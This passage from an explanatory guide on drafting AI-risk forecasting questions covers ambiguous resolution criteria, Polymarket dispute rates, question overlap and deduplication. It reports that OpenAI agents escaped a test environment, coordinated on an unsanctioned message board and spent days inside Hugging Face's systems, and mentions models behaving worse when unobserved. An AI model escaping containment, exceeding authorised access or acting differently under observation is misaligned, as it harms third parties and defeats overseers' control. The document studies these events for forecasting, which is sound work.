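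None of these contracts is known to have been written by a model, but models face the same difficulty. Both people and models tend to picture a typical suit or performance and forget the odd ones. One way to check a draft is to invent two borderline cases and see whether the criteria settle them. Single words can also be a warning sign. The instructions for Bosse and colleagues' ambiguity verifier give "endorse" as an example of a word likely to cause trouble.

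A question with an exact threshold can seem precise even when a key term is undefined, as with Claude's question about sanctions. A 50% cut in sanctions could mean half as many people on the list, half the value of frozen assets, or half as many restricted goods. A useful check is to ask what the percentage is a percentage of. The choice of source also matters. In an example from Bosse and colleagues' forecasting instructions, one reputable source's figure for Ukrainian debt is nearly four times another's because the two define the debt differently.

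FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* advises deciding which event counts and naming the document or announcement that would prove it happened. This works well for a company's stock market listing but less well for whether someone wore a suit, because no document certifies that an outfit is a suit and the question writer would have to describe the clothes that count.

Longer drafts aren't necessarily better. Gemini's were too long, and Adler thought their inconsistent definitions of sources could be fatal. If one sentence gives priority to a government's own figures and a later one gives priority to a news agency's count, the question has no answer when the two disagree. Readers of a long draft should check whether it names more than one source and, if so, which takes priority.

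### Premises that are out of date

A model may write about a situation that has already changed, as with the space mission that had been moved to 2026. It may also write a question whose answer is already public. Chandak and colleagues found that this can happen when a news article reports an event late.

A premise that is correct when a model writes the question can quickly become outdated. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions asks whether the US government would shut down for at least five consecutive days between October 15 and December 31, 2025. Their system wrote its questions between September 27 and October 2. A shutdown began on October 1 and was still going on when their forecasting agents did most of their research, on October 21–23. Unless the criteria excluded shutdowns that started earlier, the answer was Yes before any model gave a probability.

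The background section is the best place to look for outdated information. Bosse and colleagues told their refining agent to describe the current situation there and, for questions about a number, to give its latest value. If the background has no recent date, the model may have relied on its training data. A one-minute search for the latest news on the main event catches most postponed launches and bills that have already passed.

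### Outcomes that are almost certain

ChatGPT's questions about the UN fit the topic but didn't account for Russia's veto. Russia is a permanent member of the Security Council and can block any resolution, so a question on whether the Council will act against Russia has an obvious answer. ChatGPT seems to have included the UN because it usually comes up in discussions of war, even though the veto limited what it could do in this one.

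A reader can spot a question whose answer is already nearly certain by listing everyone who would have to agree before it could resolve Yes. If one of them has both the power and a strong reason to refuse, the question is probably pointless. For a question with a numerical threshold, the reader can instead compare the threshold with the current value and the usual rate of change.

A question with a low probability can still be useful, since 1% and 3% chances of a deadly AI-assisted attack might justify different precautions. But asking whether Russia will vote to condemn itself is not useful, because the reason for the 1% probability is obvious and no one's plans depend on the exact number.

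### Announced plans with short deadlines

Questions about announced plans can also have near-certain answers, though this is less obvious. Bosse and colleagues noticed that many of their questions were about whether a large institution would, within three months, do something it had announced. These almost always resolved No. Examples include whether Canada Post and its union would ratify collective agreements by a certain date, and whether the EU would meet various policy deadlines.

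The pipeline probably encourages such questions. The news article describes a plan and the instructions require an answer by December 31, so the model asks whether the plan will be carried out by then, even though that date has little to do with how long the institution needs. One question in the set is whether the EU would publish a regulation on old vehicles, with a binding minimum for recycled plastic, by the end of 2025. For the answer to be Yes, the European Parliament and the member states had to agree on the text, adopt it and publish it within about three months.

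These questions look uncertain. The institution has said it intends to act, and the date is specific, so a verifier could easily rate the question highly. The forecasting models may also have given too much weight to announced plans. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. Bosse and colleagues didn't test whether announced plans caused this gap, so other kinds of question may account for some or all of it.

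A reader can recognise one of these questions by comparing its deadline with the institution's own timetable and counting the formal steps that remain. If the institution never mentioned the date in the question, the model probably took it from its instructions. A few such questions do little harm, but in a set full of them, anyone who predicts that governments will be slow scores well, even if they know nothing about the subjects.

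This matters for AI risk because many possible questions are about promised laws, standards and safety institutes. Bosse and colleagues' observation is about large institutions, particularly governments, and it may not hold for AI companies, which can release a model or change a safety policy within days. Nobody has measured how often questions about AI companies' announced plans resolve Yes.

### Proving that nothing happened

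Somebody usually has to establish that an event did not happen before a question can resolve No. This is easy when the event would have been big news. If the United States had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard, so the lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't. A lack of reports is only weak evidence that an obscure event didn't happen.

One question in Bosse and colleagues' set was whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list, under either of two executive orders, between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly. They found no search results suggesting that this had happened, but few newspapers count additions to a sanctions list, and a careful person could have checked the list itself. Most AI agents that Bosse and colleagues had used could not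 reliably fill in search forms, open content that loads after a click or extract values from long PDF files. Those agents date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A harder case is a question on whether the EU or Italy would formalise financing, or publish a tender, for an East African extension of the Blue-Raman cable by the end of the year. If an official quietly signed a financing agreement, newspapers might not report it. Even a patient person could struggle to prove that the answer is No, because there may be no complete list of such agreements to check.

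Web pages that change cause another version of this problem. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road safety programme on its awards pages between October 15 and December 31. By January, the live page may differ from what it showed in December. Gemini 3 Pro checked the current page, found a "last updated" date within the right period and gave an answer. Opus 4.5 sometimes recognised that it couldn't verify the answer, and with a different prompt it found saved copies of the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive.

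A reader can check a question by asking what would show that the answer is No. A complete, dated register is enough. An absence of news is enough only if journalists would certainly have covered a Yes. Otherwise, the criteria should say what happens if nobody finds evidence. For example, the question could resolve No unless one of three named newspapers reports the event by a given date. The question would then be about what gets reported, but people could at least agree on the answer.

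Resolvers who answer No whenever they find no report of an event mostly err by marking unreported events as not having happened. Forecasters who correctly gave those events a high probability then get worse scores than they should. For questions about harmful AI incidents, which companies may prefer not to publicise, these errors could make the world look safer than it is.

### What disputes on Polymarket show

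Some of these defects cost money on prediction markets. When a market on Polymarket ends, someone proposes an outcome, which becomes final unless another person challenges it within a set period. A challenge counts as a dispute and can lead to a vote like the one that decided the market on Zelenskyy's suit. In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) studied 802,863 resolved markets that opened between January 2023 and May 2026. Of the 529,408 with an available dispute history, 1,634 (about one in 320) were disputed, and these accounted for 8.6% of the money traded in that group.

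The dispute rate varied greatly with the type of resolution source.

| Source named in the contract | Markets | Share disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic price feed on a blockchain | 3,907 | 0.08% |
| Official sports source | 212,163 | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 13,128 | 0.26% |
| Only the contract's own description | 126,708 | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 12,746 | 1.01% |
| Entertainment industry references, such as box office trackers | 475 | 3.79% |

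The last rate comes from only 18 disputes, so it could easily be too high or too low. The other rates fit the defects described above. Traders seldom argue when a source reports a number directly, and argue more when somebody has to interpret news coverage. Contracts on whether a person or news outlet would mention a keyword, like Kalshi's "turf" market, had a dispute rate of 1.64%.

These raw rates mix several causes. Disputes are more common in some subjects and periods than in others, so contracts with difficult wording might appear risky only because many of them are about politics. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore used a method from the study of rare diseases. They compared each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones that had the same topic, quarter of the year and type of source, which gave them 6,520 contracts for comparison. Differences in topic, date or type of source could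 no longer explain the results.

In this matched comparison, each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules went with 23% higher odds of a dispute (95% confidence interval 14% to 34%). At that rate, rules four grades harder would have more than double the odds. Contracts with a clause about special cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of those without. But among contracts with such clauses, those that covered special cases more fully had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suspect that people add these clauses when they already expect trouble, in which case the clauses would mark risky contracts without making them riskier.

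The matched contracts had the same type of source, so the comparison couldn't show whether the type of source mattered. To estimate this, Mahrous and Di Pietro fitted a separate model to the full sample, adjusting for topic and quarter. The odds of a dispute were about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable source as for those that used an automatic feed (odds ratio 4.93, confidence interval 3.25 to 7.47). The first group includes contracts whose source the researchers' software couldn't read, so some may have named a good source.

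These are all associations. The same person chooses a contract's subject, source and wording, and a careless writer may get several of them wrong at once. The amount traded may also affect disputes, since traders have more reason to challenge an outcome when they stand to lose a lot, but the analysis did not adjust for it. A dispute also doesn't always mean that the wording was bad. Contracts on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall within 15 minutes had an above-average dispute rate of 0.40%, though their wording leaves little to interpret. Finally, the contracts are not known to be model-written, so the study can't show how often models make these mistakes.

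Wen and colleagues found that disputes are hard to predict from the wording of a contract. They gave four language models the rules and dates of 549 disputed Polymarket events and 549 undisputed ones, and had the models predict which would be disputed. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time and identified only about a third of the disputed events. GPT-4o was right 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes come mainly from what happens later, such as conflicting reports, incomplete evidence and delays in official confirmation.

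This is compatible with Mahrous and Di Pietro's results because disputes are so rare. Their statistical model, which also used the topic and type of source, gave a disputed contract a higher risk score than an undisputed one 78% of the time. But of the 5% of contracts it scored as riskiest, only about 1.7% had a dispute. Difficult wording and a missing source can raise the risk several times over and still leave it small, so these signs are better for deciding which drafts to read carefully than which to throw away.

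## Why are questions about AI risk harder to write than most?

The Polymarket contracts with the fewest disputes took their answers from an automatic price feed. Questions about AI risk rarely have a comparable source. Even a draft that avoids the general defects can have problems, because people disagree about the main terms, companies keep many of the facts private, and the usual measures of AI can go out of date within months.

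*AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list from 2023, helps show how much of the subject is hard to turn into forecasting questions. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, commissioned it. People wrote the questions, so the difficulties come from the subject rather than from a language model's habits. The compilers rated each question's importance from one to three stars and labelled most of the three-star questions by what someone could do with them, sometimes with more than one label.

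| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FT | Suitable for a forecasting tournament | Will at least one leading AI lab have no internal safety team by 2030? |
| UF | Looks like a forecasting question but is unresolvable, or too hard to resolve | Will an AI have invented at least one promising idea for making AI safe by 2030? |
| RP | Needs a research project | What fraction of labour will AI automate between 2023 and 2040? |
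| FE | Suits a rough estimate built from a few known numbers | How many working GPUs are there worldwide? |
| DG | Needs somebody to gather data | By what year will 15% of new US patents be for designs generated mainly by AI? |

The compilers call the line between FT and UF fairly arbitrary. A strict platform such as Metaculus would accept fewer of the questions, and a relaxed one more.

### Terms that people define differently

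AGI is hard to define, and RAND avoided doing so by asking about a government's declaration instead. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, mentions a fellow forecaster who knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" testable. Better AI hasn't settled the definition, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of past forecasts, argues that "AGI" becomes less useful as a term over time, which makes precise wording more important.

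"Misalignment" roughly means that an AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend. One question on the 2023 list is whether any leading lab will report a model that "behaves worse" when, and because, it thinks nobody is observing it. Resolving this question requires a standard for "worse", and the compilers admit that theirs is ambiguous. It is even harder to establish the "because". A model might behave differently in a test just because the test is artificial, so a resolver would need evidence about the model's reasons.

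"Caused by AI" is a problem in another three-star question, on the chance that an AI will persuade a human to commit a crime for the AI's own purposes. Suppose a chatbot encourages someone who was already planning a fraud. Resolving the question would mean deciding whether the person would have gone ahead anyway and whether the chatbot had purposes at all. The compilers labelled it UF. They point to a narrower question, on when the US financial regulator will accuse someone of securities fraud "substantially aided by AI systems". An accusation is public and has a date, but "substantially" still needs a rule. The narrower question also covers people who use AI as a tool for fraud, which is a different danger from an AI persuading someone to commit a crime for its own purposes.

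Even technical terms need careful definition. Forecasters often measure AI training in floating point operations, or FLOPs, which are single calculations on decimal numbers. Sempere points out that the numbers can be 64, 16 or 8 bits long, and that people disagree over whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. The 2023 list counts every operation once, whatever its size. It defines a "leading lab" as one that, within the last two years, has done a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest so far. Unlike a list of company names, this definition can include newcomers, but it works only while somebody keeps track of the largest runs.

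Sempere recommends asking several overlapping questions about a vague concept and combining the forecasts into an index, an approach from a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. This costs more, and forecasters may find it dull to answer five versions of the same question. Sempere also thinks some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", would still be ambiguous.

### Facts that stay inside companies

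AI incidents have no official count comparable to the monthly government report on coal's share of American electricity. The 2023 list nevertheless includes a question on how many times, by 2028, an AI lab will catch a model behaving worse when it thinks nobody is watching. An accurate count would require every lab to look for such behaviour, recognise it and publish it. A doubling in the reported number could mean that models had become worse or that labs had become more open.

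Two pairs of questions on the list show how to get around this. One UF question is how many AI labs will have let an outside evaluator, the Alignment Research Center, examine a model before release. The FT version is how many labs will be *publicly known* to have done so. Another UF question is whether the leading American labs will have a de facto agreement to avoid training runs above a certain size. The FT version is whether they will have a public agreement to do so.

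Adding "publicly" makes a question resolvable, but it also changes the answer. If four labs allow an examination but only two announce it, the answer becomes two instead of four. The forecaster has to predict both what labs will do and whether they will announce it.

Expectations about what companies will publish have affected real forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which 421 people made predictions at the start of that year. One question was about the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking-competition tasks. The median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. Many forecasters thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because these would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this was one of two main reasons for the underestimate, though only a few dozen people explained their forecasts.

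Outsiders also depend on what companies let them see after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. To investigate, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had to work on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact parts of their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. METR, the evaluation organisation that employs Wijk and Cotra, wants future investigators to have much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training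 data. A person resolving a forecasting question has none of this access.

### Rankings and yardsticks that don't last

In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model trade on Kalshi for 26 days with $200 of real money. They dropped one market because its rule was too vague. The market, titled "What will be the top AI model this month?", would resolve Yes if a particular version of Claude was the "top-ranked AI model" at 10:00 AM Eastern Time on April 30, 2026. The rule didn't specify which ranking to use. LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, can rank models differently from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, so the answer would have depended on which ranking Kalshi chose.

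Later versions of the market specify LMArena's ranking, which removes the ambiguity. But the question then becomes which model's answers people prefer, and a model can be popular without being the most capable or the most dangerous. A language model drafting a question about "the most powerful AI system" also has to pick a ranking, and that choice partly determines what the forecast means.

A question can also depend on a measure that is later dropped. The 2025 survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for persuasion from medium to high, and the median forecaster gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the question ended without an answer. Organizations change names too. The 2023 list refers to the Alignment Research Center's evaluation project, which has since become METR.

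Even if a benchmark still exists when a question resolves, it may give a poor answer because nobody has run it properly. The survey's question about RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems, resolved at 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1. But that score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI notes that two other strong models might have done better if tested.

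The 2023 list includes a question worded to avoid this problem. It is about when AI will reach 95% on RobustBench, a leaderboard for models that resist inputs designed to fool them. The question resolves when somebody builds a model that could reach 95%, even if nobody submits it. If the leaderboard closes, a panel of judges makes its best guess.

### Answers that come too late

Some of the questions people care about most are whether AI will permanently disempower humanity or cause a catastrophe that kills more than 5% of the population. If the answer is Yes, it comes too late to help anyone, and the forecasters who predicted it may not be alive to collect a prize. Sempere notes that good outcomes also distort incentives. If AI makes everyone extremely rich, a prize for predicting this is worth little, so a forecaster who wants the prize has a reason to say No.

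A forecast can also change what happens. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 20%, governments take precautions in response, and the disaster doesn't happen. The forecast looks too high, although it may have been right when they made it. Asking for the chance of disaster *if nobody takes precautions* would avoid this, but once governments act, nobody can resolve the question.

One way to get an earlier answer is to ask forecasters what another group of forecasters will say in a year's time about the distant event, but they must then also guess about the other group. A more common method is to use nearer events as stand-ins. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues for a portfolio of questions, since the ones most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve rigorously.

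### A council of judges

For questions with no good source, the 2023 list proposes a "resolution council", a group of people who would use their best judgement to resolve the question. Many of the tournament-ready questions depend on it. The council would estimate the size of the largest training run, decide whether the EU's response to AI had been "very lax, lax, stringent, or very stringent", and rule on what counts as predicting a model's misbehaviour from its internal workings alone. For the question about an AI persuading someone to commit a crime, it could answer with a probability if the platform allowed it.

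Parallel Forecast, which published the guide to technical questions, had already launched a council of volunteer AI researchers, partly to handle questions about things that AI could do but nobody has made it do. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had predicted that by 2020 a program would play Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The methods of 2020 could very plausibly have done it, but if nobody had built the program, the question would strictly resolve to No. A council could answer the more interesting question of whether it was possible.

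Judges help most when the facts are public and the wording is vague, and much less when the facts are secret. The list's compilers leave the council to estimate how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI, though they note that China probably won't disclose the figure. They also concede that the council might know no more than the forecasters do about how much extinction risk comes from a training run many times larger than GPT-4's.

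If a council decides the answer, the question also becomes one about what its members will think, rather than about the world. Some of the list's deadlines are in 2050, when many of the judges will have retired. When a model drafts a question that resolves "according to a panel of experts", a reviewer should therefore ask who is on the panel, who pays them, and what happens if they never meet, because the model may have made up the panel.

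### Thresholds that AI soon passes

The question of when an AI will solve one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems has only one star on the 2023 list. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054.

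In the table, the 2025 forecasts are medians from the survey of 421 people. The two 2026 forecasts come from Todd. The FrontierMath figure is Todd's own, and the other is what most forecasters on a panel expected.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
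| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

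The last two forecasts were too high, so forecasters do not always underestimate. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and AI, underestimate AI progress every year, but adds that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. There is also evidence that people who expected very fast progress overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

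The gap between benchmarks and everyday work may matter more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. A benchmark threshold may therefore be too easy to reach, while a threshold for AI's effects in ordinary workplaces may be too hard.

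A language model can't reliably judge from memory whether the answer to a question is still uncertain. For example, a model that reads a paper from early 2025 might propose asking whether any AI will score above 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2027. That threshold seems high if the latest score the model knows is 2%, but AI passed it long ago. Asking about several thresholds instead of one makes it less likely that all the answers will be obvious.

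Writers should also check a benchmark's maximum possible score. RE-Bench's theoretical maximum, averaged over its problems, is about 1.82, yet some people in the 2025 survey forecast higher scores. A draft question with a threshold of 2 would look ambitious but could never resolve Yes.

### Repairing one question

One invented example is the question "Will an AI system cause a major cyberattack by the end of 2027?" The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of this question because the main facts are public. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live services. Wijk and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. The Decoder gives July 9 as the reported start of the break-in. The agents stayed active for four and a half days, and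 Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions from its logs. OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings on August 26, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

Under the original wording, one reader could answer Yes because AI agents attacked a company, while another could answer No because people at OpenAI had set the agents to work or because the attack wasn't "major". Seven repairs address this ambiguity.

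1. Actor. "An AI system" becomes "one or more AI agents", defined as programs built on a language model that choose and carry out their own actions on a computer. The plural matters, because many agents carried out the July attack together and somebody could argue that no single system was responsible. The break-in now meets this condition, but "cause" and "major" still leave the answer open.

2. Causal role. "Cause" could include a criminal who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a scam email. The new wording requires the agents to carry out the break-in themselves, without anyone having directed them to attack a real outside organisation. A simpler phrase, "without being told to hack", would wrongly exclude the July case, since hacking was the purpose of the test. With "a real outside organisation", the case counts.

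3. Severity threshold. A minimum number of deaths would be a clear test of "major", but it would exclude the July break-in. Financial losses are hard to use because victims may not publish them. The new wording therefore requires at least 72 hours between the agents' first and last unauthorised actions in the victim's production systems. The July agents were active for about 108 hours, so they pass. They would also pass a 24-hour threshold, but that may soon be too easy: in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. A seven-day threshold would exclude the July case.

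4. Named source. The question now resolves from a public report by the organisation attacked or by the developer of the agents. The report has to establish who attacked, that nobody directed them to, and how long they were active. OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's reconstruction together cover these points, so the break-in passes. Allowing two reports to be combined is important, because a developer may know why its agents acted while only the victim has the logs.

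5. Fallback source. If those reports are missing or incomplete, a public report by METR or a national cybersecurity agency can fill the gap. If sources conflict, METR or the agency takes priority over the developer, which has a reason to play down the incident. If no permitted source establishes all the facts, the answer is No. Without OpenAI's report, the July case could still pass, using Wijk and colleagues on the agents' behaviour and Hugging Face's logs on the duration. However, those investigators needed OpenAI's permission to work there. If it had refused, the answer might have been No, even though the break-in happened.

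6. Dates. The original question had a last day but no first day, so the July break-in could have settled it before anyone made a forecast. The new wording covers January 1 to December 31, 2027. The July 2026 case now fails, as it should, but the same events in July 2027 would pass. The main reports came out about six weeks after the attack ended, so a break-in in late December 2027 might not have a full account until February. The sources therefore have until March 31, 2028 to publish.

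7. Edge cases. Agents that share information or access count as one group, which covers the message board. The first unauthorised action must fall in 2027. A break-in that the victim agreed to, such as a security test, doesn't count. Nor does an attack that a person aimed at one real company and that then spread to others. If the July events happened again in 2027, they would meet all four rules.

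The repaired question reads:

> **Will AI agents break into an outside organisation and stay active there for 72 hours in 2027, without anyone directing them to attack it?**
>
> This resolves Yes if one or more AI agents enter an outside organisation's production systems without its permission, and their first and last unauthorised actions there are at least 72 hours apart. The first must occur in 2027 (UTC). An outside organisation is one that neither developed nor was running the agents. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out its own actions on a computer. Agents that share information or access count as one group. The incident does not count if anyone directed the agents to attack a real outside organisation. Public reports by the attacked organisation or the agents' developer, published by March 31, 2028, must establish these facts. Reports by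 METR or a national cybersecurity agency, published by the same date, may supply missing facts and override the developer's report if the two conflict. Otherwise, this resolves No.

This version is much easier to resolve but covers far less than the original. If criminals used AI agents to shut down a hospital network for a month, the answer would be No, because people chose the target. The answer would also be No if agents caused a blackout within an hour and then stopped. The 72-hour rule measures how long agents remain active, which depends partly on how quickly the victim notices and is a poor measure of the damage. Agents that attacked only their own developer's computers wouldn't count either, although such an attack could be an early sign of lost control.

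The final probability also combines the chance of a break-in with the chance that somebody documents it. If a qualifying break-in in 2027 has a 50% chance of happening, and the permitted sources would have a 60% chance of publishing enough to prove it, the correct forecast is 30%. A regulator who read that as the chance of a break-in would underestimate the danger. Another question, about attacks that people direct, could cover part of what the second repair removed, but its writer would have to decide how much help from AI is enough to count.

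## How are duplicate questions found, and why do they matter?

Repairing each question individually can still leave a poor set, because some questions may reword others or depend on the same event. A hundred questions can then provide only as much information as a few dozen independent ones.

### Four kinds of overlap

One question on Metaculus is whether any of several AI companies will be nationalized before January 1, 2030. A second question could overlap with it in four ways.

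| Kind of overlap | Second question | What the first answer reveals about the second |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The same question, word for word | Everything |
| Paraphrase | Will a government take ownership of one of these companies by the end of 2029? | Nearly everything, unless the resolution criteria differ |
| Ladder of dates or thresholds | The same question with a deadline of 2028 or 2035, or about at least two companies | Often everything: a Yes by 2030 means a Yes by 2035 |
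| Shared cause | Will the US pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030? | Something: a disastrous theft of an AI model could lead to both |

Paraphrases and neighbouring steps of a ladder are near-duplicates, because the answer to one question largely determines the answer to the other. People write ladders too. *Long list of AI questions*, which uses the same stars and labels as the 2023 list in the previous section, includes one on how many times the computing power needed to match the best benchmark results of April 2023 will have halved by 2025, 2030 and 2035.

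Questions with a shared cause are harder to spot than duplicates. Bosse and colleagues published five example questions from their group on extreme weather, and four are about the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season: the number of named storms, the number of major hurricanes, the total storm energy and the official verdict on the season. None are duplicates, but a busy season makes Yes more likely on all four. Bosse and colleagues had told their agents to keep questions independent, so that nobody could do well by betting on a few underlying factors. But each agent worked from a single seed and couldn't see the others' questions.

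### What overlap costs

Suppose a set has n questions in clusters of m. A forecaster's scores on two questions in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. Scores in different clusters are unrelated.

If each score has variance σ², the total for one cluster has variance mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ), because each score varies by itself and also moves with the other m − 1. The average over all n questions then has variance (σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ). An average of independent scores would have variance σ² divided by their number, so the set is worth this many independent questions:

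Effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 questions fall into 20 clusters of 5, with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 within each cluster, they provide as much information as 100 / 3.4, or about 29, independent questions. With this much clustering, it would take about 1,160 questions instead of about 340 to tell a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 60%.

Adding questions to an existing cluster soon adds little. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on drawing repeated answers from a language model, gives the same formula for a single cluster and an upper limit of 1/ρ on the effective number. With ρ = 0.6, the limit is about 1.67. Five questions about one AI bill then count as 1.47 independent questions, and a sixth raises this only to 1.5, while a question about something unrelated would raise it to 2.47.

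The 0.6 is only an illustration, and a real value would have to come from resolved questions. The formula also assumes that clusters are unrelated to each other. That is probably optimistic for AI risk, since a sudden jump in what AI can do would affect questions about cyberattacks, laws and jobs at once.

Overlap between questions also rewards gambling, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose 50 questions about AI rules all resolve Yes if a bill passes and No if it fails, and the bill has a 50% chance of passing. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. A gambler who says 100% each time gets a perfect 0 if the bill passes and the worst possible score, 1, if it fails. The gambler's average score of 0.5 is twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler has a 50% chance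 of beating the honest forecaster.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters gamble in this way. Even without deliberate gambling, whoever picks the best of many forecasters will tend to pick one that was overconfident and lucky. The researchers recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that one election or pandemic can't decide the result.

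### Matching the wording

The way to find duplicates with the least computation is to look for identical text. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, turns each text into a short code and removes any text whose code has already appeared.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) audited OpenForesight, the question set that Chandak and colleagues built from news articles. They found 429 cases in which two parts of the dataset shared a question number, but the questions were different every time. They note that their audit couldn't detect reworded duplicates. If one version of a question were in the training data and another in the test, a forecaster could get the answer right from memory.

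The next step up is string similarity, which measures how many characters two texts share. Hillebrandt used a standard Python function that doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the texts. It can be badly misleading for forecasting questions:

- "Will OpenAI be nationalized before 2030?" and "Will Anthropic be nationalized before 2030?" score 0.89, though they are about different companies.
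- "Will OpenAI be nationalized before 2030?" and "Will the US government take over OpenAI by the end of 2029?" score about 0.46, though they ask almost the same thing.

When Hillebrandt set the threshold at 0.50, the program flagged 82 pairs, and the vast majority were false alarms caused by shared phrases such as "by December 31, 2027". The 16 finished questions form only 120 pairs, so if the program was comparing those, it flagged about two-thirds of them. At 0.78, it flagged two pairs, both genuine duplicates, but it would have missed a paraphrase with a score of 0.46.

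### Matching the meaning

Embeddings handle paraphrases better. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

Bosse and colleagues computed an embedding from each question's title and description, then grouped the questions using DBSCAN, a standard clustering method, at a similarity of 0.85. If A is close to B and B is close to C, DBSCAN may put all three in one group even though A and C are less alike. Each group is therefore only a set of possible duplicates, so they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the true ones.

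The right definition of "duplicate" to give the judging model depends on the purpose. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of how well models recall facts, uses a narrow one. For each test question, its pipeline finds the ten most similar training questions, keeps those with a similarity score above 0.8, and has a model decide whether each asks for exactly the same fact as the test question. Two questions about different facts concerning the same person don't count as duplicates. A rule this narrow would keep every step of a date ladder.

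*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) goes to the other extreme. Its pipeline shows the writing model the questions already accepted and forbids any new one that could be solved by the same mental steps, even if the numbers or names differ. This prevents duplicates instead of removing them later, but the rule would be too broad for forecasting. Predicting whether China will require safety tests for AI may take the same kind of reasoning as predicting whether Britain will, and a regulator could still need both answers.

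Test makers outside forecasting also disagree about how similar questions must be to count as duplicates. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up test of factual knowledge, used a similarity threshold of 0.77, which cut 3,095 questions to 2,871. The original test had 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. *QuantEval* (2026), a finance test, removes questions only if their similarity is above 0.92.

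| Work | Texts compared | Measure | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillebrandt, drafts | Proto-questions | Matching characters | 0.70 | Removal |
| Hillebrandt, final report | Finished forecasting questions | Matching characters | 0.78 | A flag for the reader |
| *CuratorKIT* | Training data | Shared three-character sequences | 0.85 | Removal |
| *SimpleQA Verified* | Factual questions | Embeddings | 0.77 | Removal |
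| *Beyond Reasoning* | Factual questions | Embeddings | 0.80 | A model judges the pair |
| Bosse and colleagues | Forecasting questions | Embeddings | 0.85 | A model judges the pair |
| *QuantEval* | Finance questions | Embeddings | 0.92 | Removal |

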